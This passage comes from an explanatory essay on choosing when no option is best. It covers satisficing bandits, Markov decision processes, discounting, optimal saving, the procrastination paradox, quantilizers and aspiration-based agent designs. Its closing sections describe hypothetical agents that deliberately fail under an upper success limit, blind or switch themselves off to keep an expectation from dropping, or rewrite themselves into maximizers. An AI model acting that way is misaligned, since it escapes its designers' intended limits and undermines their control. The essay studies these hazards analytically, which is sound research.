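Simon's seller knows what an offer is worth as soon as it arrives. But often people can find out how good an option is only by trying it many times, because luck affects each result. Researchers study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses one of several "arms", each of which gives random rewards with an unknown average. The learner's *regret* is the total reward it loses, on average, compared with always choosing the best arm.

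When there are very many arms, looking for the best one can be hopeless. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) starts with a case in which each of *K* arms has a fixed reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1. After *t* tries, the chance of having found the best arm is at most *t*/*K*, but a learner can expect to find an arm worth at least 1 − ε in about 1/ε tries, however large *K* is. With infinitely many arms, the rewards have a supremum of 1, but almost certainly no arm reaches it, so there is no best arm and near-optimality is the natural standard.

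Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. With infinitely many arms, some untried arm is always better than those already tried, so the algorithm never chooses the same arm twice. Russo and Van Roy modify it to look for the first arm within a set distance of the supremum.

A rough calculation gives the best value for that distance, ε. The learner loses about half a unit on each failed try, then about ε/2 in every round after it settles on an arm. If each round counts for α times as much as the one before, those later rounds add up to about 1/(1 − α) rounds. The total loss is then roughly 1/(2ε) + ε/(2(1 − α)), which is smallest when ε = √(1 − α). If α is 0.99, the learner should settle for the first arm worth at least 0.9, and it loses about 10 units, compared with 50 for Thompson sampling. As α approaches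 1, the best ε shrinks to 0, much as the best level for exponential draws rises without limit when the penalty for each draw falls to 0.

Russo and Van Roy also prove bounds for random rewards between 0 and 1, assuming that the arms' averages are independent draws from a known distribution. Let δ be the probability that an arm is within the chosen distance of the supremum. The modified algorithm's discounted regret, measured against that good-enough level, is at most of the order of √(1/(δ(1 − α))), apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do much better in the hardest cases, where the very best arms are too rare to be worth looking for but satisfactory ones are fairly common.

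The modified algorithm also did well in a simulation with 400 arms, some of which shared features that affected their rewards. Its average reward per round over the first 50 rounds was 1.21, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling.

Other researchers fix the level in advance and count only the amounts by which a learner falls short of it. With finitely many arms and no prior knowledge of how good they are, ordinary regret, which is measured against the best arm, must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, because a learner who wants the best arm must keep checking the others. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, show that the same holds for a learner who wants to be certain that an arm meets a fixed level. If the learner needs less confidence, such as 95 percent, total regret can stay below a fixed limit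 however many rounds there are. They assume that at least one arm meets the level.

Part of this improvement comes from the definition of regret, which excludes an arm's shortfalls once the learner is confident enough in it, even if the arm is in fact below the level. If those shortfalls counted, a learner with a 5 percent chance of settling permanently on an arm 0.2 below the level would have an expected shortfall of 0.01 a round, which adds up without limit.

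A learner can avoid this by continuing to monitor the arm it has chosen. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi study a rule that does this by scoring each arm. The score is the arm's average reward so far minus the aspiration level, multiplied by the number of times the learner has tried the arm. The learner always chooses the arm with the highest score. Suppose one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and another 0.6 over two. With an aspiration level of 0.7, the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the learner explores the less familiar arm. With a level of 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so it stays with the familiar arm, even though the other has a higher average.

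Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if at least one of a finite number of arms is above the aspiration level, the learner eventually chooses only such arms. If the level lies midway between the best and second-best arms, even ordinary regret stays finite. They derive this second result with some approximations and support it with simulations. It is consistent with the logarithmic law, because someone who can set the level there already knows something important about the rewards.

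Feng and colleagues extend constant regret to problems with infinitely many arms, counting every shortfall. In each round, their algorithm, SELECT, runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for a while and picks at random one of the arms that algorithm used. It then tries this arm many times and keeps using it as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward stays at or above the level. When the estimate drops below the level, SELECT starts a new, longer round.

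Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best arm exceeds the level by Δ. The table gives the order of the total expected shortfall, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. No entry depends on the number of rounds.

| Available options | SELECT loses at most | In the hardest cases, any algorithm loses at least |
|---|---|---|
| *K* separate arms | *K*/Δ | *K*/Δ |
| Points in a *d*-dimensional region, with rewards that form a single hill or plateau | A polynomial in *d*, divided by Δ | 1/Δ (for *d* = 1) |
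| Points in a *d*-dimensional cube, with rewards that change by at most *L* per unit of distance | *L*^*d*/Δ^(*d* + 1) | *L*^*d*/Δ^(*d* + 1) |

The bound is therefore large when the level is just below the best arm. Halving Δ doubles the bound for separate arms and multiplies it by sixteen for a three-dimensional cube. If no arm reaches the level, SELECT does about as well as the ordinary algorithm it uses. SELECT can occasionally lose far more than its average, so Feng and colleagues also designed a version that makes very large losses much rarer while keeping the expected shortfall constant.

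All these guarantees assume that the arms' average rewards never change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that a single change at an unknown time rules out constant regret in general, even if some arm is always above the level. The lowest achievable regret is then proportional to the number of periods between changes times the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the learner knew when the changes would come, it could restart at each one, and the logarithm would disappear.

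A run of bad results may be bad luck or a real change. A learner that reacts quickly will abandon good arms, but waiting for stronger evidence increases its losses when an arm has really become worse. The longer the learner continues, the more chances it has to mistake bad luck for a real change, so it needs more evidence before it switches. Zhang and colleagues find that constant regret is possible again if one arm is satisfactory throughout and no satisfactory arm ever becomes unsatisfactory.

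## What do planning algorithms do when no policy is best?

Unlike a bandit learner, which has to learn what its options are worth, a planning algorithm may have the exact value of every option and still have no best one to carry out.

Researchers usually describe planning problems as Markov decision processes. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) describes the parts of such a process. At each step, a decision-maker observes the state of a system and chooses an action. The action brings a reward, which may be zero, and moves the system to its next state, perhaps at random. The state includes everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy specifies what to do in every situation the decision-maker may reach, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward.

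### A machine that may cash in once

In one example, a machine can either wait or stop at each step. Waiting gives no reward. Stopping at step *t* gives a reward of 1 − 1/*t*, so the reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. The states are the step numbers plus "finished". No policy is best, because stopping one step later always gives more, and never stopping gives nothing. Hutter (2006) uses these rewards in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* to show how planning can go wrong.

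Leaving the timing to chance doesn't help. If the machine cashes in with the same probability *p* at each step, its expected payoff is 1 − *p* ln(1/*p*)/(1 − *p*).

| Chance of cashing in at each step | Average step at which it cashes in | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.993 |
| 0 | Never | 0 |

Every reduction in *p* raises the expected payoff until *p* reaches 0. A learning algorithm that adjusted *p* in small steps to raise the payoff would keep lowering *p*, and the machine would take longer and longer to cash in.

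Many planning algorithms give each state a value, the supremum of what policies can earn from there. At step 100, cashing in earns 0.99. Waiting leads to a state worth 1, because cashing in later can earn amounts arbitrarily close to 1. An algorithm that picks the action with the higher value therefore waits at step 100. It waits at every other step for the same reason, so it never cashes in and earns nothing. The value of 1 is correct, but the machine could approach it only by following a different policy.

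### Discounting

The standard remedy is to discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward at step *t* is multiplied by 0.99^*t*. Waiting one more step after step *t* multiplies the discounted payoff by 0.99*t*²/(*t*² − 1). This ratio is above 1 before step 10, equal to 1 at step 10 and below 1 afterwards, so steps 10 and 11 tie as the best.

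Discounting works here because it removes the sudden drop in value at "never". As the step gets later, the discounted payoff of cashing in approaches 0, which is also the value of never cashing in.

Discounting can also make a step best when the payoffs have no ceiling. If cashing in at step *t* pays *t* and the discount factor is 0.99, steps 99 and 100 tie as the best, with a discounted payoff of about 36.6. But if the payoff doubles at each step and the factor is 0.9, each delay multiplies the discounted payoff by 1.8, and there is again no best step. A lottery over steps can then have an infinite expected payoff, but another lottery is always better, as with Jove's lotteries over worlds.

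Hordijk and Tijms (1971), in *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming*, constructed a case in which no rule is best and none has an infinite expected payoff. Stopping in state *n* pays (1 − 1/*n*)/β<sup>*n*</sup>, where β is the discount factor. The growth in payoffs cancels the discounting, so the discounted payoffs have a finite ceiling that no rule reaches, random or not.

Even where discounting produces a best step, that step depends on the discount factor. For the original machine, a factor of 0.9999 moves the best step from 10 or 11 to 100 or 101. In general, with a factor of γ, the best step yields about √(1 − γ) less than the ceiling, the same square root as in Russo and Van Roy's calculation for bandits. As γ approaches 1, the best step goes to infinity. Hutter points out that someone therefore has to fix γ in advance, and asks how.

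The discount factor also affects choices that posed no problem before. With a factor of 0.99, the machine chooses a reward of 0.9 at step 10 over one of 1,000 at step 2,000, even if nobody minds the delay. Hutter observes that every horizon is too short for some task. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

These objections don't apply if the discount represents a real risk. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, notes that a constant discount factor is appropriate when it equals the agent's probability of surviving each step. A machine with a 1 percent chance of breaking down at each step should cash in at step 10 or 11 to maximize its expected payoff.

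Hutter also considers discounts that don't commit an agent to one time scale. If a reward at step *k* has weight 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), half the remaining weight always lies within the next *k* steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. This is attractive for a long-lived agent, but a new cash-in machine using these weights would cash in at step 2, for 0.5.

Forethought's *Evaluating the Infinite* objects to discounting of this kind, and to capping utility, because both change how we rank options even in finite cases. It proposes measuring infinite totals with the hyperreals, a number system that contains many different infinite values. That could help us compare two endless streams of reward, but it doesn't help with the cash-in machine, whose payoffs are ordinary numbers we can already compare.

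### Horizons and averages

Another remedy is to give the machine a last step, *m*, and count only rewards up to then. The best policy is then to wait until step *m* and collect a reward of 1 − 1/*m*. This makes sense if the machine will stop at a known time. But Hutter notes that people often decide how long to run a system by how well it performs, and they might well switch off a machine that does nothing until its last step.

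When the last step, *m*, is unknown, one approach is to let *m* grow and choose the policy that the answers approach. For this machine, that policy is never to cash in, which is the worst of all. Hutter sums this up as "Immortal agents are lazy", although the agent in his main example never stops working. If it works for *k* days in a row, it may take *k*² days of holiday, and only holidays count as reward. An agent that lives 110 days should work for the first 10 and rest for the other 100. One that lives 10,100 days should work for the first 100. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work first, and in the limit it never takes a holiday.

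Programs for games such as chess often use a moving horizon, looking a fixed number of steps ahead from the current one. Suppose the cash-in machine looks only at the current step and the next. It will plan to wait now and cash in at the next step, because that pays more. One step later it will make the same plan again, so it never cashes in, even though its horizon is short.

A third approach is to maximize the average reward per step over the whole future. This works well for the agent with holidays, which can work one day and take one off, work two and take four off, work three and take nine off, and so on. The share of working days shrinks toward zero, so the average reward approaches 1, the highest possible. This approach doesn't help with the cash-in machine, because a single payment averages 0 over an endless future. Every policy therefore ties as the best, whether it pays 0.5, 0.99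 or nothing.

A finite delay, however long, also leaves the average unchanged. As Hutter points out, an agent can often do anything for the first *k* steps, then follow an optimal policy, and still have the same average. The agent with holidays could therefore work for a million years before starting its schedule.

### When an optimal policy exists

The usual theorem covers discounted problems with bounded rewards and a finite number of actions in each state. These problems have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and doesn't use chance. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) gives a version that also limits the value of any policy to at most *R*/(1 − γ), where *R* is an upper bound on the rewards and γ is the discount factor. For example, with rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy is worth more than 100.

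The proof starts with any estimates of the states' values and updates them repeatedly. Each update replaces a state's estimate with the reward for the best action there plus γ times the estimate for the next state. If γ is 0.9 and two sets of estimates differ by at most 10, they differ by at most 9 after one update and at most 8.1 after two. The difference keeps shrinking toward zero, so all starting estimates lead to the same final values. A policy that always takes the best action according to those values earns them, because discounting shrinks any reward it keeps postponing toward zero.

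Without discounting, updates that start from different estimates may not converge to the same values. If every waiting state of the cash-in machine has an estimate of 1, an update changes nothing. An estimate of 5 in every waiting state also stays the same, because the update takes the larger of the payoff for cashing in, which is below 1, and the next state's estimate, which is 5. *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes assumptions, due to Tseng, that make undiscounted updates converge to one answer. One is that every policy is "proper", meaning it is certain to finish eventually. The cash-in machine violates this assumption because a policy can wait forever.

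Discounting doesn't guarantee a best policy if a state offers infinitely many actions. Suppose a machine has infinitely many buttons, and button *n* gives a reward of 1 − 1/*n*. The rewards are bounded and immediate, but no button is best. Hordijk and Tijms's example shows that the theorem can also fail when the rewards are unbounded, even with only two actions in each state.

*Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that when there are finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy exists under discounting, average reward or a finite horizon. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) cites a similar result for undiscounted total reward, provided the totals are well defined. Much recent language model training uses that setting, with a single reward at the end of the model's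 output. These results don't cover the cash-in machine because its payoff depends on a step count that can rise forever, which gives it infinitely many states. With finitely many states, it would have finitely many payoffs, and one of them would be the highest.

Yet even a machine with two states can lack an optimal policy if we evaluate its rewards differently. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*. In the first state, the machine can stay and earn 1, or switch and earn 0 for that step. After switching, it earns 1.5 at every step forever. The evaluation gives half its weight to the long-run average and half to a discounted total, in which the steps count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

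The machine should switch at some point to raise its long-run average from 1 to 1.5. It loses a reward at the step when it switches, but this loss matters less the later it comes. Switching at step *n* is worth 1.25 − 1/2^(*n* + 2), which rises with *n*, and never switching is worth only 1. No policy is therefore best for the combined evaluation, although each half has a best policy on its own.

Some evaluations, such as the long-run average, give no weight to any single step. Neyman proved in 2023 that optimal policies exist for such an evaluation if the evaluation respects the "time value of money", meaning that it values one stream of rewards at least as highly as another whenever the first stream's running total is never behind the second's. The main result of Flesch and colleagues is that without this principle, an optimal policy may not exist.

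In their example, a machine repeatedly chooses between earning 1 now and 0 at the next step, or the reverse. Half of the evaluation rewards taking the 1 now as often as possible. The other half gives full credit for taking it later once every 2^*n* steps, however large *n* is. Such a policy is worth 1 − 1/2^*n*, so taking the later reward more rarely is always better. But if the long-run frequency of taking it later is zero, the value falls to 1/2. This has the same structure as cashing in with a smaller and smaller probability. The evaluation is odd and had to be constructed carefully, so the example seems more important as a limit on what can be proved than as a warning to engineers.

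*Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) points out that with infinitely many states, there may be no optimal policy even when the only aim is to maximize the probability of reaching a goal. The devil's game is a problem of this kind if we ignore the days of torment. But near-optimal policies still exist, because no probability exceeds 1, and they can work without memory or randomness.

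As with other options, near-optimal policies exist whenever the supremum is finite. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) defines the undiscounted value of a state as a supremum over policies, and its bounds require that value to be finite. The cash-in machine's supremum is finite, so it has near-optimal policies, but it needs some way to commit to one.

### Saving forever

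Economists encountered the same difficulty when they asked how much a country should save. Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper is the classic treatment. A country can consume its income or invest it to raise its income in later years. If future well-being counts as much as present well-being, a small sacrifice now may produce benefits every year forever.

*On the Existence of an Optimum Savings Program* (Chakravarty, 1960) examines a savings model by Jan Tinbergen in which each unit of capital always produces the same amount. The gain from extra output over an infinite future always exceeds the loss from consuming less today. By Tinbergen's calculation, the country should therefore consume only the subsistence minimum forever, or save everything if there is no minimum.

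As with the cash-in machine, this plan is the limit of sensible plans. Every finite planning period has a best plan, in which people eventually enjoy what they have saved. As the period gets longer, they enjoy it later, and in the limit they never do. Chakravarty points out that the limiting plan can't maximize total well-being, since it gives people the minimum at every moment.

A second problem, which the cash-in machine doesn't have, is that many plans produce an infinite total of well-being, so we can't rank them by their totals. Ramsey avoided this by assuming a highest possible level of well-being, which he called bliss, and minimizing the total shortfall from it. This works if people can reach bliss with a finite amount of consumption, because the shortfall is then zero from some date onward.

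If people can approach bliss but never reach it, the shortfalls may still add up to infinity over time. Suppose the shortfall is 1/*C* when consumption is *C*. If consumption grows by the same amount each year, the shortfalls behave like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which has no finite sum. If it grows by the same percentage each year, the sum is finite. Chakravarty adds that whether the sum is finite can depend on how we measure well-being. With a shortfall of 1/*C*², even growth by the same amount each year gives a finite sum, although both scales rank levels of consumption in the same order.

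Discounting future well-being can make the total finite, but only if the discount and the declining benefit of extra consumption together outweigh economic growth. Chakravarty thinks that assuming this in advance largely prejudges the question. The same condition fails when the machine's payoffs double and the discount factor is 0.9.

Tjalling Koopmans found a limit in the other direction. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a Vatican conference, a discussant summarizes his result that a negative discount rate leaves no utility function to maximize over an infinite future. A negative rate gives later generations more weight than earlier ones. Planners therefore can't choose such a rate over an endless future, even if they want to be generous to later generations. The discussant reports that Koopmans was surprised that the open-endedness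 of the future restricts what people can prefer.

Economists can also compare plans by their running totals, without adding up an infinite future. Under the overtaking criterion, one plan is better than another if its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Cai and Nitta show that, under two fairly general conditions, the limit of the best finite plans is optimal by this criterion. Some condition is necessary because, for the cash-in machine, the limit of the best finite plans is to wait forever. Cashing in at any step overtakes waiting forever, and cashing in one step later is better still.

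The criterion can fail in more ordinary models too. *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (1999) discusses Markov decision processes in which no policy is optimal by this standard. *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time* (Fabbri, Faggian and Freni, 2016) reports an undiscounted growth model that has no optimal plan, even though it has a unique "golden rule", the best steady state the economy could maintain.

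### Trusting a later self

An agent can also delay forever when acting now would be perfectly good. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem, the procrastination paradox, in 2013. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents a version in which an agent's only goal is to press a button, and it doesn't matter when. If the agent does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step.

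The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that it will press it later. It concludes that it will press the button eventually either way, so waiting does no harm. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

In the formal version, the agent presses the button by default and does something else only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To prove this about waiting, it has to assume that whatever its later self proves is true, and its later self uses the same proof system. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a proof system that includes the assumption that everything it proves is true can prove any statement, including that waiting is harmless.

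Pressing the button at any step achieves the goal completely, so all the pressing times tie for best. The agent goes wrong because it falsely believes that it will press the button later. The cash-in machine has a reason to delay even without a false belief. If it is certain that it will cash in at step 100, and is right, it would still do better to change to step 101.

The two problems also differ in whether a tie-breaking rule helps. If the button is worth 1 whenever the agent presses it, pressing and waiting both have a value of 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* notes that, without discounting, the values of actions may not determine the optimal policy, and they don't here. An agent that acts whenever waiting is no better will press the button at once and lose nothing. This rule doesn't help with the cash-in machine, because waiting has a strictly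 higher value than cashing in at every step.

One way to prevent the paradox is to stop the agent from trusting its later self's proofs. It then can't show that waiting is harmless, so it presses the button. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that the agent also can't approve obviously safe changes to its own program, because that requires trusting the resulting program.

They discuss two partial solutions. The simpler one uses a series of proof systems, each of which can prove the reliability of only the one below it. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify seven changes to itself, and after that it has to fall back on its default. Such an agent could put off pressing the button at most seven times.

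The other solution allows an endless series of changes, but each version trusts its successor's proofs only for claims that something holds at every moment, where each moment can be checked separately. An example is the claim that the AI never destroys the world. "I will press the button eventually" isn't a claim of this kind, because no finite period of waiting could refute it. If the agent discounts future rewards, it can put claims about its total reward into the permitted form, since rewards after a late enough date can make only a small difference.

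The paradox also arises without formal proof. The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an endless line of agents who use probabilities. Each must press the button if it is less than certain that a later agent will. The only consistent beliefs are that every agent is certain that it or a later agent will press the button, but these beliefs don't require any particular agent to press it. One commenter compares this to a proof by induction with no base case. If there were a last agent, it would have nobody to rely on and would press the button.

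*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* suggests a remedy for a similar "procrastinator paradox" about washing the dishes. If you assume that dishes you don't wash now will never get washed, washing them now becomes critical. The same assumption would make the agent press its button immediately, which is one of its best options. It would also make the cash-in machine stop by step 2, but with a payoff of at most 0.5.

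## Can artificial agents be built to aim at good enough?

The cash-in machine never collects its reward because its algorithm takes the higher-valued action at every step. AI safety researchers have designed agents that choose differently, mostly because designers rarely manage to specify everything they care about, and an agent that maximizes an incomplete measure of value can do great damage. For instance, an agent told only to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. Some of these agents can also choose an option when none is best.

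### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer chooses in three steps:

1. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability. This might be the probability that a person would take the action.
2. It ranks the actions by expected value and keeps the top share, *q*, of the total probability.
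3. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose option *n* is worth *n* and has a base probability of 1/2^*n*, so the base distribution has an expected value of 2. The options from 4 onward have a total probability of 1/8, so a quantilizer with *q* = 1/8 draws only from those. Their probabilities become eight times as large, which gives an expected value of 5. If *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer keeps all the options from 5 onward and part of option 4's probability, for an expected value of 5.25.

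The values here are the same as in the genie's offer, but the quantilizer can act because the base probabilities add up to 1, so there is always a top eighth to draw from.

Taylor proves that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. "Harm" here means a cost that the agent's measure of value leaves out. The bound holds because no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the base distribution models a person who would crash the market one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will do so at most one time in 100,000.

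| *q* | Options it draws from | Expected value | Expected harm, compared with the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 2 | The same |
| 1/2 | *n* ≥ 2 | 3 | At most 2 times |
| 1/8 | *n* ≥ 4 | 5 | At most 8 times |
| 1/1,024 | *n* ≥ 11 | 12 | At most 1,024 times |
| 1/1,048,576 | *n* ≥ 21 | 22 | At most 1,048,576 times |

Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, explains that the bound applies when the effects the measure leaves out can only be losses. Suppose a person is equally likely to take either of two actions, one with a hidden loss of 1 and the other with a hidden gain of 1. The average hidden effect is 0, so the bound, which is a multiple of that average, is also 0. If the action with the hidden loss ranks higher on the measure, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 always takes it and loses 1.

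According to MIRI, no other method that limits harm in this way does better than quantilizing. A quantilizer is therefore a kind of maximizer. It chooses the best lottery among those that make no option more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. In this example, one of those lotteries is best even though no option is.

But somebody has to choose *q*, and they can't do so on expected value alone. Expected value rises by 1 each time *q* halves, so a smaller *q* is always better, but at *q* = 0 there is nothing left to draw from.

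A designer who knows how harmful the base distribution is can find a best *q*. Suppose its expected harm is 0.001, measured in the same units as value. At *q* = 1/1,024, the harm could be as high as 1.024. Halving *q* again would add 1 to the expected value but 1.024 to the possible harm, so a designer who wants the best guaranteed result should stop there. The harm sets the stopping point, much as the cost of looking sets the aspiration level in a search. If the base distribution were harmless, there would again be no best *q*. In practice, the designer is unlikely to know the harm, since it consists of whatever the measure of value leaves out.

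The result also depends heavily on the base distribution. If each option were nine tenths rather than half as likely as the one before it, the same *q* of 1/8 would give an expected value of about 30 instead of 5. MIRI acknowledges this and adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Repetition weakens the harm bound because the multipliers compound. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with *q* = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely.

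Suppose the cash-in machine's base distribution gives cashing in a probability of 1/2 at each step. If the machine quantilizes once over the possible dates with *q* = 1/8, it draws a date from step 4 onward and earns at least 0.75. It can't draw "never", which has base probability 0. But if it quantilizes afresh at every step, it ranks waiting above cashing in, so the top eighth consists entirely of waiting and it never cashes in. A quantilizer therefore avoids "never" only if it can commit to the date it draws.

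LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Researchers still cite the quantilizer, for example in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), as a way to limit how hard an agent optimizes a faulty objective.

### Aiming at a target

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project that designs agents to meet constraints instead of maximizing. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* describes the project's simplest algorithm, which gives the agent a target for the expected total of some measure, such as the number of apples it brings home. The expected total has to equal the target, because a target of "at least five apples" would still allow the agent to maximize.

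Suppose one action is worth 2, another is worth 10, and the target is 5. The agent takes the second action with probability (5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 3/8, and the first with probability 5/8, so the average is 5. This step works with any two actions if one is worth at most the target and the other at least the target, so it doesn't require a best action.

In tasks with several steps, the agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after each action. In the example that comes with the algorithm, a household robot can walk to the market, take public transport or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples, so walking gives between 3 and 6 apples. Public transport arrives in time with probability 2/3, so it gives between 2 and 4 on average. Staying at home gives none.

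Suppose the robot's target is an average of 2.5 apples. If it considers walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack. If it considers public transport instead of walking, it always takes public transport, because 2.5 is within the range of 2 to 4 apples it can average that way. The target is a quarter of the way up that range, so if the robot reaches the market, it sets a new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It can meet this by buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market two thirds of the time, it brings home 2.5 apples on average.

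An agent can hit the right average and still be unsafe. For example, an agent with a target for the Earth's average temperature could meet it by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The SatisfIA algorithm is designed to avoid such extremes by keeping each action's target as close as possible to the overall one. It also allows different pairs of actions to randomize between, so designers can add safety criteria for choosing the pair.

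In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the method to several measures at once. For example, a shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. They suggest preferring actions that keep the total predictable, that resemble what a person would do, or that avoid states where a malfunction could throw the world into disorder. They advise against maximizing even these safety criteria, and suggest choosing at random with more weight on the safer actions.

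### What happens without a last step?

Both versions come with a proof that the agent meets any reachable target if its model of the world is correct. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and that the agent never returns to a state it has left. Every task therefore ends, totals are bounded and a best policy exists. According to a footnote to the basic algorithm, the proof might also cover endless tasks, with some extra work to check that the expected totals are well defined.

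That check is not enough for the cash-in machine. Its expected totals are well defined, but the algorithm still fails. Suppose the target is 0.93. Cashing in at step *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*, which is below the target up to step 14 and above it from step 15 onward. If the machine waits, it can still reach any average from 0 to just below 1, including 0.93. The algorithm therefore waits at every step, and the machine earns nothing.

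The proof applies if the machine has a last step. If that is step 20, the machine waits until then and cashes in with probability 0.98, for an average of 0.93. But the later the last step, the longer the machine waits.

A better repair is to measure the reachable range with two moderate policies instead of the best and worst ones, an idea mentioned with the basic algorithm. For example, one policy could cash in at step 10 and the other at step 20, each cashing in immediately if its step has passed. The machine then waits until step 14, cashes in there with probability 0.7, and otherwise cashes in at step 15. Its average is exactly 0.93, and it doesn't need a last step. But the designer has to choose the target and the two policies, and the algorithm provides no basis for choosing 0.93 over 0.99.

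### Making sure

A modest target can still lead to endless effort if the agent has to be certain of reaching it. Suppose a robot has to deliver a box with at least nine paperclips in it. It can count them as often as it likes, and after *n* counts the probability that the box holds at least nine is 1 − 1/*n*. If the robot maximizes this probability, no number of counts is best, because one more count always raises it, and a robot that always counts once more never delivers the box. Limiting the number of paperclips has only replaced one problem that has no best option with another.

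In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) imagines an agent whose utility stops rising at a certain number of paperclips, and notes in passing that it might "obsessively count" the ones it has. He contrasts it with a satisficer that is content when the *expected* number reaches nine, for instance when it is 90 percent sure of having made ten.

The satisficer doesn't have to keep counting, but it will accept gambles that would almost certainly leave it with no paperclips. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that it would accept one chance in 10^100 of making 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is ten.

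Requiring a stated probability of success avoids both problems. With the method of Dima and colleagues, a designer can set a minimum probability below 1 for each desired event and a maximum probability above 0 for each undesired one. If the robot must be 99 percent sure that the box holds at least nine paperclips, 100 counts are enough, and the gamble does not meet the requirement.

Any higher count passes too, so a designer could tell the robot to stop as soon as it reaches 99 percent. Or the designer could add an upper limit, say 99.5 percent, which would allow between 100 and 200 counts.

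An upper limit on an agent's chance of success can make it fail on purpose. Suppose the limit is 99.5 percent and the only available methods succeed 50 percent and 99.9 percent of the time. The agent then has to use the worse method at least 0.8 percent of the time. That may not matter for making paperclips, but it would be hard to defend for a fire alarm. Stopping at the first sufficient level seems better when success itself does no harm.

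The designer also has to word the requirement carefully. If the robot must *make sure* that its estimate of 99 percent is correct, it can keep checking forever. It is also risky to require that the expected result never drop below the target. A comment on Armstrong's post suggests that an agent could meet this requirement by reaching the target and then blinding itself or switching itself off, since no new information could then lower its estimate.

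### Would a satisficer build a maximizer?

Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so putting one in charge should give an expected result at least as good as leaving a satisficer in charge. For an agent that can rewrite its own program, making this change may be simpler than carrying out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that unless programmers rule out this change, we should assume satisficers are as likely as maximizers to be dangerous.

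A commenter gives an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes on to the next round, where she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. If she remains a satisficer, she will take the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. If she becomes a maximizer, she will refuse the nine, so she expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9, and she rewrites herself because this meets her target.

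Sally's problem is that she can't commit in advance to refusing the nine paperclips. If she could, she could reach her target without becoming a maximizer. Another commenter points out that some agents already choose whole strategies instead of individual moves, so they wouldn't need to rewrite themselves. The example also depends on Sally's target being equal to the most she can expect, since with a target of 8.5 she could stay as she is.

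The argument shows that becoming a maximizer is one way for a satisficer to reach its target, but it may have others. Which one it takes depends on how it chooses among good-enough plans, which the definition of satisficing doesn't specify. If it takes the first such plan it finds, and building a maximizer is a short and obvious plan, Armstrong's worry is justified.

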